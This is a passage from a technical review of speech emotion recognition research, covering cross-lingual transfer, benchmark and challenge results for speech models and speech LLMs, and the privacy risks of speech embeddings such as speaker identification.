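The results on other datasets fit this explanation. On film reviews, XLS-R scored .169 and the "robust" model .539. On IEMOCAP, where word associations learned from podcasts help less, the scores were closer, at .399 and .448. But all of these tests were in English, so they don't show whether multilingual pretraining helps with other languages.

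Pretraining on the target language can help. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how well versions of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on Chinese and on German recognised four emotions. With classifiers trained on Chinese labels, the Chinese model recognised the emotion in 91.4 percent of Chinese clips and the German model in 84.2 percent. With German labels and clips, both were right about 99 percent of the time. The German dataset has only one actor, so the classifiers were trained and tested on the same voice, which left little room for a difference between the models.

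*MERBench* (2024), a benchmark for recognising emotion from speech, text and video, reports that speech models generally do better when their main training language matches the test language. It also finds exceptions, which it attributes to some models capturing tone of voice better than others.

Pretraining a model on a language does not guarantee good results in that language. In *Prosody as Supervision*, Girish, Akhtar and Singh (2026) tested MMS, a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on about 491,000 hours of speech in 1,406 languages. These presumably include Spanish and Greek. With labels from the target dataset, MMS classified 96.5 percent of Spanish clips correctly, compared with 72.6 percent for the ordinary wav2vec 2.0. On Greek, however, MMS scored 61.6 percent and wav2vec 2.0 scored 73.4 percent.

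### How many labels a new language needs

Arousal has long been easier to transfer between languages than valence. *Cross-lingual and Multilingual Speech Emotion Recognition on English and French* (2018) trained networks on conversations in one language and tested them on the other. The networks could partly distinguish high from low arousal, but their valence predictions were no better than chance.

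The same pattern appears with newer models and spontaneous Finnish speech. Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen (2026), in *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability*, used embeddings from ExHuBERT, an emotion recogniser whose training data included no Finnish. They trained a small network on the embeddings of about four hours of labelled Finnish clips and tested it on other speakers. The network had a CCC of .650 for arousal but only .221 for valence. The hand-crafted eGeMAPS features scored .536 and .116.

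Finnish text features did slightly better than ExHuBERT on valence, with .266, and much worse on arousal, with .196. Combining text and audio raised valence to .428, but that system also used the listeners' arousal ratings as an input, which a deployed recogniser would not have.

*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes* measures how much labeled speech a model needs in a new language. It starts with a WavLM Large fine-tuned on 104 hours of English podcasts, then fine-tunes it again on 1 to 20 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin. For comparison, it fine-tunes another WavLM Large directly on 102 hours of Mandarin. Two hours of Mandarin were enough for the English model to match the comparison model on arousal, but valence took 20 hours. With 10 hours, the English model's arousal CCC was .548, against .554 for the comparison model.

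The conditions favour transfer, because both corpora consist of naturalistic online recordings and use the same rating scale and annotation method. The comparison model was also easy to match on valence, since its CCC was only .271. Its CCC on dominance was .087, and the only explanation the paper offers is possible labelling errors.

Geng and colleagues also tested recognisers trained without labels in the target language. The Chinese wav2vec 2.0, with a classifier trained on Chinese emotion labels, correctly classified 62.8 percent of German clips, 36 points below its score with German labels. In the other direction, the German model scored 52.2 percent on Chinese. Adapting the models with small trainable modules, still without target labels, raised these scores to at most 70.7 and 58.5 percent.

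People did better than the models. Chinese listeners who had never learned German identified 73.3 percent of the German emotions. German listeners who had never learned Chinese identified 82.6 percent of the Chinese ones, slightly more than the Chinese listeners did. The voice evidently carries cues that work across the two languages and that the models did not use. The test had only six listeners in each group and 48 clips per language, so differences of a few points mean little.

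### Adding unlabelled speech

Unlabelled recordings are much easier to collect than emotion labels. In *Learning More with Less*, Gong, Shi and colleagues (2025) used such recordings to improve recognisers for Urdu, German and Bangla. Their baseline is the encoder of a small, English-only version of Whisper, fine-tuned on emotion labels from MSP-Podcast and IEMOCAP. They tried two ways of adding target-language speech that had no emotion labels.

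The contrastive method first trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to clips from the same speaker and different embeddings to clips from different speakers. The loss has nearly the same form as wav2vec 2.0's, with clips in place of codes. Each batch has four clips from each of 16 speakers, taken from recordings in the three target languages in Common Voice, a large public collection. The method then fine-tunes the encoder on English emotion labels. It needs speaker labels, but most public datasets include them.

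The alternative is Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL), which has no negative examples. It makes two altered copies of a clip, for example by hiding parts of the spectrogram, and trains one network to match another network's output for the other copy. The second network follows the first through a moving average, as in data2vec. Gong and colleagues combine this with emotion recognition in one loss:

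Loss = (1 − λ) × emotion loss + λ × BYOL loss

The emotion loss uses only English clips, while the BYOL loss uses clips in all languages. During training, λ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which gradually gives the emotion loss more weight. The table shows macro-F1 for four emotions.

| Test set | Baseline | Contrastive | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| URDU (Urdu) | .547 | .629 | .653 |
| EmoDB (German) | .750 | .901 | .732 |
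| SUBESCO (Bangla) | .572 | .711 | .641 |
| RAVDESS (English) | .514 | .519 | .561 |

The contrastive method improves scores in all three target languages. BYOL improves the Urdu and Bangla scores but slightly lowers the German one, although Gong and colleagues write that both methods beat the baseline on all three. Their headline gains of 10.6, 15.2 and 13.9 points come from whichever method did better on each test set.

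To improve emotion recognition, Gong and colleagues train an encoder to tell speakers apart, which is the opposite of SISER's approach. They argue that this training makes the encoder rely on the voice instead of English words and sounds that could mislead it in another language. On German, the contrastive model confused sad clips with neutral ones, and angry clips with happy ones, much less often than BYOL did. Having more German training data may also have helped, since BYOL's German data came from a much smaller dataset.

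*Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) removes speaker information and uses emotion labels from a few languages to bring clips with the same emotion closer together, whatever their language.

On Urdu, the contrastive method lowered accuracy on women's clips from the baseline's 74 percent to 41 percent and raised it on men's clips from 54 to 73 percent. The overall score still improved because 86 percent of the test set is male. Gong and colleagues suspect the cause is that Common Voice's Urdu recordings are mostly of men. BYOL, which does not use speaker labels, had a smaller gap between women and men, with accuracies of 55 and 66 percent.

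### Learning from laughter and crying

Girish and colleagues replace labelled speech with labelled non-verbal sounds such as laughs, sobs and sighs. These contain no words, so a recogniser trained on them cannot pick up associations that hold in only one language. Their system, NOVA-ARC, learns from these sounds and then adapts to unlabelled speech from the target dataset. Its best encoder is voc2vec, a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on about 125 hours of non-verbal sounds.

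NOVA-ARC matches each frame to one of 256 learned codes that represent vocal patterns and combines the code with the original frame. It then rescales the result to reduce differences in intensity, such as those between a sob and a sad sentence, and pools the frames into one embedding per clip. Each emotion's prototype is the average embedding of the sounds labelled with that emotion.

To adapt, the system compares a batch of 16 unlabelled speech clips with the prototypes. A method called optimal transport distributes the emotion labels among the clips so that the total distance between clips and prototypes is small. A clip near the sadness prototype might get a soft label of 0.8 for sadness and 0.2 for fear. The system then trains on these soft labels along with the true labels of the non-verbal sounds.

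All distances are in hyperbolic space, where room grows rapidly with distance from the centre. This suits tree-like structures, such as broad families of emotion that divide into specific emotions. With ordinary distances, accuracy on the speech in ASVP-ESD, the dataset that also supplied the non-verbal sounds, fell from 92.4 to 87.3 percent.

The table shows percent accuracy for five emotions, so random guessing would score about 20%. In the last two columns, the only emotion labels come from non-verbal sounds.

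| Test set | WavLM, target labels | voc2vec, target labels | voc2vec, no adaptation | NOVA-ARC with voc2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESD (Spanish) | 68.4 | 49.0 | 54.7 | 90.7 |
| AESDD (Greek) | 84.3 | 35.9 | 56.9 | 84.4 |
| EmoDB (German) | 96.3 | 44.7 | 57.9 | 92.5 |
| RAVDESS (English) | 85.7 | 36.5 | 60.0 | 93.8 |
| CREMA-D (English) | 86.7 | 42.3 | 61.3 | 91.3 |

When NOVA-ARC was trained on ASVP-ESD's labelled speech instead of its non-verbal sounds, accuracy on these five datasets was 5 to 12 points lower. This supports the idea that laughter and crying are better training data than speech from another dataset.

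But the results are hard to believe without replication. voc2vec is 6 to 24 points more accurate after training on laughs and sobs than after training on labelled speech from the test dataset. Non-verbal sounds may well provide useful cues, but labelled speech from the same dataset should help at least as much. Girish and colleagues compare their results with two standard adaptation methods, which score 53.5 and 50.8 percent on the speech in ASVP-ESD, below the 62.2 percent that voc2vec scores with no adaptation. They also write that WavLM and similar models do better than voc2vec when the labels come from speech in another dataset, but voc2vec is ahead on all five test sets in their table.

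The tests also favour the method. All five datasets in the table contain acted speech, and the five emotions leave out neutral, the most common one in ordinary speech. Optimal transport assigns emotions to each batch in the same proportions as in the labelled sounds. If 30 percent of those sounds are happy, 30 percent of the label weight in every batch goes to happiness, even when none of the 16 speakers sounds happy. A set of customer calls with few happy callers would therefore give the system many wrong labels to learn from.

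## Are newer and larger models still improving emotion recognition?

Emotion recognition improved markedly when researchers began fine-tuning large self-supervised models, and scores on podcast speech have kept rising since. Most of the recent gains come from adding text models, combining several recognisers and training them more carefully, and newer speech models have contributed less. Speech LLMs do poorly without fine-tuning on emotion labels, but with it they can beat frozen speech models, mainly on larger datasets.

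### The same rules for 43 models

A typical paper compares its new recogniser with scores copied from other papers, which may use different data and settings. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 replication study by training 43 audio models themselves. The oldest approach feeds hand-crafted features from 2009 into a small network. Some later networks first learned to classify photographs and then treat a spectrogram as a picture. The most recent models are versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper.

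The models had to recognise four emotions in MSP-Podcast, and two or five classes in FAU-AIBO, the recordings of German children from the 2009 competition. In the first phase, all models used the same optimiser (the rule for updating weights), learning rate (the size of the updates) and number of passes through the data. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then took the five best models for each dataset and tried other optimisers, learning rates and, on FAU-AIBO, batch sizes. The table shows average recall (UAR) on MSP-Podcast in percent, where guessing would score 25.

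| Model | Fixed settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, 12 layers, already trained on podcast ratings | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| HuBERT large | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large "robust" | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, VoxPopuli | 56.1 | 55.4 |
| EfficientNet | 53.7 | 53.1 |

HuBERT large is a fairer test than the top model of what self-supervised pretraining adds, because its pretraining used no emotion labels. After tuning, it scored 9.3 points higher than EfficientNet, an image network and the best of the other models. Their 95 percent confidence intervals are far apart (61.5 to 63.3 and 52.3 to 54.0), but they account only for the limited number of test clips, not for variation between training runs.

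Earlier progress was slower. With the fixed settings, the best network using hand-crafted features scored 50.5 percent, only three points less than EfficientNet.

On FAU-AIBO, 15 years of research have brought little improvement. The table compares some of the tuned models with older results.

| System | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 baseline | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 2009 winners | 70.3 | 41.7 |
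| Best 2009 entries combined | 71.2 | 44.0 |
| Spectrogram network from 2019 | – | 45.4 |
| CNN14, a convolutional network | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 12 layers | 71.7 | 44.8 |
| Whisper, smallest version | 70.7 | 45.4 |

The confidence interval for wav2vec 2.0 on two classes runs from 70.6 to 72.8, so its half-point lead over the combined 2009 entries could easily be chance. The new models also had an advantage, because Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose each one's settings by its test score to measure its best-case performance. The 2009 teams each had 25 attempts at the test set.

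Results on FAU-AIBO may not reflect progress on other datasets, though. wav2vec 2.0 learned from English speech, mostly by adults. The children also use a limited vocabulary, which gives little information to a model that relies on words. Whisper learned to transcribe German, among other languages, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that this helped it on the five-class task.

### Is there a plateau?

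The study's abstract describes "diminishing returns and a plateau" since the arrival of transformers. The study's main evidence is rank correlations across the 43 models. On podcasts, average recall correlates at .05 with a model's year of publication, .03 with its number of parameters and .10 with the computation it needs. The highest correlation on any task is .23, for computation on five-class FAU-AIBO.

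These figures are too uncertain to establish a plateau. All nine 95 percent confidence intervals include zero, and the one for year of publication on podcasts runs from −.29 to .39, which is compatible with a moderate decline or a moderate improvement.

Failed training runs also distort the correlations. Four of the ten versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper scored exactly 25 percent on podcasts. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was too high for some of them, and the small batches of four clips may have contributed. Wagner and colleagues had successfully fine-tuned three of these four models on podcasts. The four self-supervised models that did learn ranked in the top four of 43.

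The tuning phase was too short to correct this. It covered only the models that had already done well and allowed five passes through the podcasts, compared with 30 in the first phase. Two of the five models scored lower after tuning.

The study also omits the models most relevant to recent progress: WavLM, XLS-R, emotion2vec, the large versions of Whisper and speech LLMs. Its newest speech models date from 2022, so it cannot show whether later ones are better. Because it compares different designs, it also cannot show whether a particular design improves as it grows. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and in their discussion they call the answer inconclusive, which fits the evidence better than their abstract does.

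Their warning about settings is more convincing, because HuBERT large gained 5.4 points from better settings, more than the 3.3 points that separated it from EfficientNet before tuning. Researchers who tune their own model more carefully than the models they compare it with can therefore report progress where there is none. Small differences mean little even after tuning. CNN14 scored 69.2 percent on two-class FAU-AIBO with the fixed settings but 67.2 percent after a search, even though the search included the same optimiser and learning rate.

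Larger models can also be less consistent across speakers. On two-class FAU-AIBO, the rank correlation between a model's size and the Gini coefficient of its scores across speakers was .53, so larger models tended to have more unequal scores. On podcasts, the correlation was close to zero (−.07).

Language models did well at recognizing emotion in podcasts from transcripts alone. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on automatic transcripts, and it reached an average recall of 56.4 percent, higher than every audio model in the study except the self-supervised ones. BERT, an older and much smaller text model, scored 52.8 percent. Better text models may therefore improve emotion recognition even if progress in speech models slows.

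### The 2025 challenge

Competitions give a better view of recent progress because every team has the same training data and none has the test labels. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a 93-team contest on MSP-Podcast. One task was to recognise eight emotions, and the other was to predict arousal, valence and dominance.

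The test set has 3,200 clips, 400 for each of the eight emotions. The training set has 26 neutral clips for every fearful one, so a system that learns to predict "neutral" for ambiguous clips does badly on the test. The ranking used macro-F1, and the official baseline was a fine-tuned WavLM Large.

Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *MEDUSA*, took first place by combining 14 models built from WavLM, HuBERT, Whisper and two text models. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, finished among the top three teams with only three systems. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *ABHINAYA*, used five models and came fourth. Uniyal and Abrol, in *From Pretraining to Performance*, used audio alone. The table gives macro-F1 on the hidden test set in percent.

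| System | Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Official baseline, WavLM Large | Speech | 32.9 |
| Dutta and colleagues, WavLM Large | Speech | 33.0 |
| Dutta and colleagues, SALMONN-13B | Speech | 35.3 |
| Uniyal and Abrol, WavLM Large | Speech | 36.6 |
| Feng and colleagues, three systems | Speech and text | Above 41 |
| Dutta and colleagues, five models | Speech and text | 41.8 |
| Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, 14 models | Speech and text | 43.2 |

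The winning system had an accuracy of 43.2 percent, more than three times the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. It still got more than half of the clips wrong, even though the test set leaves out clips that listeners could not agree on.

The best macro-F1 in the 2024 contest was 35.7 percent (Goncalves, Salman and colleagues, 2024, *Odyssey 2024*), so the best score rose by 7.5 points in a year. Part of the rise may come from the newer release of the corpus, since the WavLM baseline also improved, from 31.1 to 32.9 percent.

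### Where the gains came from

The winning systems used speech models that were already several years old. WavLM and HuBERT date from 2021, and RoBERTa, the text model most of the teams used, dates from 2019. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues also tried the much newer ModernBERT and found it no better. With WavLM, ModernBERT scored 42.7 percent on their own test data, while four versions with RoBERTa scored between 42.5 and 44.0 percent.

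Better training improved results from WavLM alone. Uniyal and Abrol froze the first nine of its 24 layers, summarised each layer's output by its average and spread over time, and combined the layers using learned weights. They also used focal loss, which reduces the influence of clips the model already classifies confidently and correctly. They scored 3.7 points above the baseline. Feng and colleagues scored above 37 percent with a single WavLM and no text, which was enough for the top 30 of 166 submissions.

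Seemingly minor choices can matter as much. Tzeng and colleagues combined speech and text embeddings to predict the three dimensions, with an average CCC of .605. The average rose to .649 when they changed the network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. Such a large gain from a small change suggests that the first version had trained badly.

Adding text usually improved scores. Shi, Mi and colleagues, in *Advancing Emotion Recognition via Ensemble Learning*, took sixth place and tested each part of their system on the challenge's development set. WavLM scored 38.5 percent alone, 39.5 with Whisper and 41.2 with the text model RoBERTa. All three together scored 41.5, so Whisper added only 0.3 points once the system had the text. In Feng and colleagues' tests, adding text raised WavLM from 37.6 to 38.9 percent and Whisper from 38.3 to 40.2.

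Dutta and colleagues found that text helps most with the rare emotions. On their validation clips, WavLM had an F1 of only 12 percent for fear, while Llama-3.3, a 70-billion-parameter text model that they did not train on the task, had 29 percent from the transcripts. For happiness, WavLM was ahead, with 56 percent against 40 percent. The corpus has about 1,100 fearful training clips, which is too few for the speech model to learn what fear sounds like, but a language model can already recognize frightening statements.

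This may also explain why the replication study seems to contradict the challenge. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues concluded that the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 already correctly classifies most of the clips that Llama-2 does, so adding text would help little. But they tested only anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, not the rare emotions for which text is most useful.

Combining models helps when they make different mistakes. Dutta and colleagues combined five models by voting: two used speech, two used text and one used both. The vote scored 6.5 points higher than the best single model on the hidden test set. Voting did not help Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, most of whose 14 models already combined speech with text. On their own test data, a vote of all 14 scored 43.9 percent, while the best single model scored 44.0 percent.

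They did better by training a small extra network to weight the models' predictions for each emotion. It scored 47.1 percent with all 14 models and 46.8 percent with only the best five, so the other nine added little. Averaging the weights of several such networks gave 47.2 percent with 14 models, but only 44.5 percent with five. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from data that was also used to choose between models. On the hidden test set, the system scored four points lower.

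Several teams improved their results by using clips that researchers usually discard, those for which listeners had not agreed on an emotion. These made up about 19 percent of the training clips. Feng and colleagues and Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues kept them by training on the proportion of votes each emotion received. When the winners replaced the proportions with a single label, the average score of four of their models fell from 42.1 to 38.9 percent. The difference ranged from 0.3 to 5 points, depending on the model.

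It is unclear which speech model is best. Whisper beat WavLM in Feng and colleagues' tests, but Uniyal and Abrol found the opposite. Shi and colleagues found that Whisper led by 34.2 to 32.1 percent with a plain classifier, but WavLM led by 38.5 to 36.3 percent after they added layers to both models.

The ranking of the top teams is uncertain too. One of the five models in Dutta and colleagues' system had finished only 3 of its 20 training passes by the deadline. After the team completed its training, the organisers retested the system, and its score rose from 41.8 to 44.0 percent, higher than the winner's. On the team's own validation clips, however, completing the training had lowered the system's score from 43.0 to 42.3 percent. A difference of a point or two between entries is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

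The gains were smaller in the other task. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries that took first and second place. The best entry averaged the predictions of two systems, one built on WavLM and one on Whisper with transcripts.

| System | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) | Dominance (CCC) | Average |
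|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | .639 | .623 | .478 | .580 |
| WavLM with text, balanced training data | .610 | .619 | .474 | .568 |
| Winning pair of systems | .683 | .642 | .498 | .608 |

The single WavLM model with text did worse than the baseline, so the team won largely because it combined two different speech models. Adding a third system lowered the average to .600.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues also gave the recogniser a speaker embedding, which represents who is speaking, but this lowered the average CCC on the hidden test set from .568 to .550. They think the model overfitted to the roughly one quarter of speakers who account for 80 percent of their data. Training the model to predict the speaker's gender as well as the emotion had almost no effect on the development data (.661 against .659).

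### Speech LLMs before and after fine-tuning

A speech LLM can name an emotion without further training if the prompt lists the possible answers. *VoxEmo*, a March 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests how well this works on 35 datasets in 15 languages, using two open-weight models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Each connects the encoder of Whisper large-v3 to a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

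They tried five prompts. The simplest asked for the emotion directly. Each of the others first asked the model to transcribe the words, describe the sound of the voice, do both, or do both and then explain its reasoning.

Neither speech LLM matched the supervised baselines, the frozen models from EmoBox, on any of the 30 datasets that allow a comparison. They fell short even though Zhang and colleagues used the prompt that worked best on each dataset, which no one could choose in advance without labels.

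The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On CREMA-D, Qwen2-Audio had a macro-F1 of 66.2 percent with the direct prompt and 19.5 percent when asked to transcribe the clip first. CREMA-D uses fixed sentences, so the transcript gives no clue to the emotion and probably draws the model's attention away from the voice. On speech recorded in the wild, transcribing first helped Qwen2-Audio on six of seven datasets but made Audio Flamingo 3 worse on all seven. Asking for more steps rarely helped either model, and the reasoning prompt was best for Qwen2-Audio on only three datasets.

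Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on each dataset with LoRA, which changed fewer than 0.15 percent of the weights and left the Whisper encoder frozen. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for six of the datasets. For the models without fine-tuning, it gives the score from the best prompt.

| Dataset | Clips | EmoBox baseline | Qwen2-Audio, untrained | Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | Audio Flamingo 3, untrained | Audio Flamingo 3, fine-tuned |
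|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (English and Mandarin) | 35,000 | 84.3 | 40.3 | 83.6 | 34.2 | 71.8 |
| CREMA-D (English) | 7,442 | 76.6 | 66.2 | 91.1 | 59.8 | 75.2 |
| IEMOCAP (English) | 5,531 | 73.1 | 58.2 | 82.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| CaFE (French) | 936 | 68.1 | 37.6 | 64.7 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| EmoDB (German) | 816 | 92.6 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 53.7 | 30.7 |
| AESDD (Greek) | 604 | 84.2 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 29.7 |

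Fine-tuning raised Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 by 23.7 points on average. The fine-tuned model beat the baseline on 10 of the 30 datasets and came within 3 points on another 5. Its success depended largely on dataset size: it won on 7 of the 11 datasets with at least 5,000 clips, 3 of the 10 medium-sized ones and none of the 9 with fewer than 1,000. Most emotion datasets are small, and a frozen speech model with a small classifier remains the better choice for them.

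Fine-tuning improved Audio Flamingo 3 by only 10.3 points on average and made it worse in 10 of 36 tests. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for both models, which may have suited one better than the other. The models share an encoder and are about the same size, so neither property can explain the gap between them.

Some of the high scores may come from test clips that were in the models' training data. Qwen2-Audio's developers have not disclosed its training data, and its 91 percent accuracy on CREMA-D looks suspiciously high. The best frozen model in Phukan and colleagues' comparison reached 79.7 percent, even with one fewer emotion to distinguish. Audio Flamingo 3's published training data includes IEMOCAP and MELD, but its score on IEMOCAP is not outstanding. Training on a dataset therefore does not guarantee a high score on it, but it does make a high score hard to interpret.

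The wins over the baselines also do not show that adding a language model is the best way to use a speech encoder, because EmoBox keeps its encoders frozen, while Zhang and colleagues adapted the language model to each dataset. A fine-tuned encoder would be a fairer comparison. On IEMOCAP, Ma and colleagues got an average recall of 77.4 percent from Whisper with LoRA and no language model. Qwen2-Audio still did better, at 82.7 percent, but its lead was about 5 points instead of 9.

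These results are not evidence for self-supervised pretraining, because Whisper's encoder was trained on transcribed speech, and SALMONN, the speech LLM in Dutta and colleagues' challenge entry, also uses that encoder.

Natural speech remains difficult for speech LLMs. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio averaged 66.0 percent on acted datasets but only 40.1 percent on speech in the wild, and it stayed below 40 percent on MSP-Podcast even though that corpus is large. The challenge results are similar. Fine-tuning raised SALMONN-13B from 18.6 to 37.7 percent on Dutta and colleagues' validation clips, and the fine-tuned model beat their WavLM by 2.3 points on the hidden test set. But SALMONN-13B has about 40 times as many parameters as WavLM, and Uniyal and Abrol's better-trained WavLM beat it.

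Speech LLMs may be more useful for predicting how listeners disagree. Zhang and colleagues treated the answers to their five prompts as five votes and compared them with human annotators' votes. They report that the untrained models match the spread of human opinion in a way supervised systems do not, although prompting one model five times is a poor approximation of asking five people.

Larger and newer audio models may do better than these two. In Jing and Laban's tests, gpt-audio-1.5 did well on acted sentences without fine-tuning, but much worse on the dialogue in MELD.

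## What can be inferred about a speaker from a recording or an embedding?

A recording of speech can reveal who is talking, what they say and how they seem to feel, as well as their gender, accent and health. Embeddings keep enough of this information that researchers have told speakers apart using only the embeddings of models trained to recognise emotion. The defences that best hide a speaker's identity usually also destroy much of the emotional information.

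### Who holds what

When a customer phones a company, the company keeps the recording. A firm that analyses its calls may receive the recording or only embeddings computed from it, and a manager may see only the final emotion scores. Each of them can run new models on the data they hold, as can anyone who breaks into their systems. The attack surface is every point at which someone could extract information that the speaker did not mean to give, including trained models, which can leak information about the people whose speech they were trained on.

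Attribute inference means predicting a personal trait, such as gender, a health condition or emotion, from data shared for another purpose. Someone who calls a company to get a bill corrected may not want the company to record their mood. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds age, personality, ethnic origin and social status to the traits a recording can reveal, and notes that European data protection law covers speech for this reason.

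*Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition* (Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2019) describes a design in which the user's phone computes an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and sends that to a central server instead of the recording. According to the paper, this partly hides the conversation but still exposes demographic information. The amount of exposure also depends on the kind of embedding. Some systems store one embedding for a whole clip, while others store one for every 20 milliseconds, which preserves much more of the original speech.

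### Old recordings become emotional data

Pretrained models have made it much easier to add emotion scores to recordings that people made for other reasons. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) lists free downloads of WavLM, HuBERT, XLS-R, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, as well as the 12-layer recogniser that Wagner's team released, which already predicts arousal, dominance and valence. Anyone with an archive of calls or voice messages can run this recogniser on it without collecting labels.

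Training a custom recogniser takes little more effort. *EMO-SUPERB* (Wu, Chou and colleagues, 2024) provides code that connects 15 self-supervised models to six open emotion datasets. Sampath and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on 237 hours of podcasts in about an hour. Companies need a commercial licence for some of the data, such as MSP-Podcast, but data licences do not stop anyone from using a finished model that is already public.

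Models now predict valence better, so an archive that could once show roughly how agitated callers were can also give some indication of whether they were pleased. Speakers who agreed to be recorded ten years ago could not have taken this into account.

The same embeddings can be used to make predictions about health, as in Dutta's depression test. As evidence of commercial interest, *Privacy-preserving Voice Analysis via Disentangled Representations* (Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle, 2020) cites an Amazon patent on analysing users' voices for signs of emotion and mental health conditions.

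Low accuracy protects people from having their real feelings exposed, but wrong inferences can still harm them. The winning system in the 2025 challenge misclassified more than half of its test clips, and recognisers often do worse on recordings unlike their training data. If a system wrongly labels a customer as hostile, the customer may get worse service without learning why, and has no obvious way to show that the label is wrong.

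### One frozen model, two uses

*SUPERB*, the benchmark that trains small classifiers on frozen models, provides the strongest evidence that general speech embeddings are not anonymous. It uses the same embeddings and the same kind of linear classifier to recognise emotion in IEMOCAP and to identify speakers in VoxCeleb1, a collection of YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. The identification test uses new clips of speakers who were also in the training data.

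The third task, speaker verification, is to decide whether two clips come from the same person, who may be new to the system. The system accepts a pair of clips if their similarity is above a threshold. Performance is measured by the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. An EER of 0 percent means perfect verification and 50 percent means guessing, so a higher EER is better for privacy. The table gives the results for all three tasks in percent.

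| Frozen input | Speaker identification (accuracy) | Emotion recognition (accuracy) | Speaker verification (EER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram features | No better than guessing | 35.4 | 9.6 |
| Modified CPC | 39.6 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 75.2 | 63.4 | 6.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 86.1 | 65.6 | 5.7 |
| HuBERT base | 81.4 | 64.9 | 5.1 |
| HuBERT large | 90.3 | 67.6 | 6.0 |

HuBERT Large identifies the correct speaker among 1,251 celebrities more often than it identifies the correct emotion among four. Anyone who stores its embeddings for emotion recognition can also use them to identify the speakers, if they have other clips of the same people to compare.

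The failure of a simple attack is poor evidence that an embedding is private. Modified CPC, a much smaller and older self-supervised model than wav2vec 2.0 base, recognises emotion only 2.5 points less accurately, but a single linear layer identifies barely half as many speakers from its embeddings. The larger network that the benchmark uses for speaker verification can still tell speakers apart from these embeddings with an EER of 12.9 percent, so they do contain the speaker's identity. With spectrogram features, the linear classifier fails completely, while the larger network reaches an EER of 9.6 percent.

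Gender is easier to recover than identity. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier analyses of embeddings from WavLM and a dedicated speaker recognition model, in which a linear classifier identified gender with more than 99.8 percent accuracy. Accent was harder to predict, and age was hardest.

### Speaker identity in emotion recognisers

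Training a model to recognise emotion might remove information about the speaker, since a good recogniser should treat all angry voices alike. Cai, Li Xinyuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization*, using recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0 and trained to distinguish four emotions in IEMOCAP. They trained a network with one hidden layer to identify the readers of audiobook clips from the recognisers' embeddings, then used it to verify speakers who were not in its training data.

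When speakers were verified using only emotion embeddings, the equal error rate ranged from 5.0 to 19.3 percent across four sets of audiobook clips and averaged 10.0 percent. A dedicated speaker verification system with access to the original audio averaged 5.2 percent on the same clips. Both averages are far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Some of this success may come from recognising microphones and rooms, since each volunteer probably read with the same equipment throughout. On the more varied clips of VoxCeleb1, the EER was 12.7 percent, so the embeddings seem to carry information about the voice itself. IEMOCAP has only ten speakers, and Cai and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a recogniser trained on many more, such as those in MSP-Podcast. The test does not include emotion2vec.

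Embeddings made for sounds other than speech can also reveal who is speaking. Smart speakers use them to detect alarms, breaking glass or coughing, and people often talk in the background. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier could use embeddings from four general audio models to identify five speakers in new clips, given one two-second clip of each. Chance accuracy was 20 percent.

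Balanced accuracy (average recall) was 72 percent for CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with text descriptions, and 43 to 52 percent for the other three. Gender recall was between 73 and 100 percent. The gender figures are hard to interpret because the same five people appear in the training and test clips, so a classifier that recognises their voices also gets their gender right. The study uses 100 clips in total and includes no speech models. Given the SUPERB results, wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT would probably reveal more about the speaker.

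### Turning embeddings back into speech

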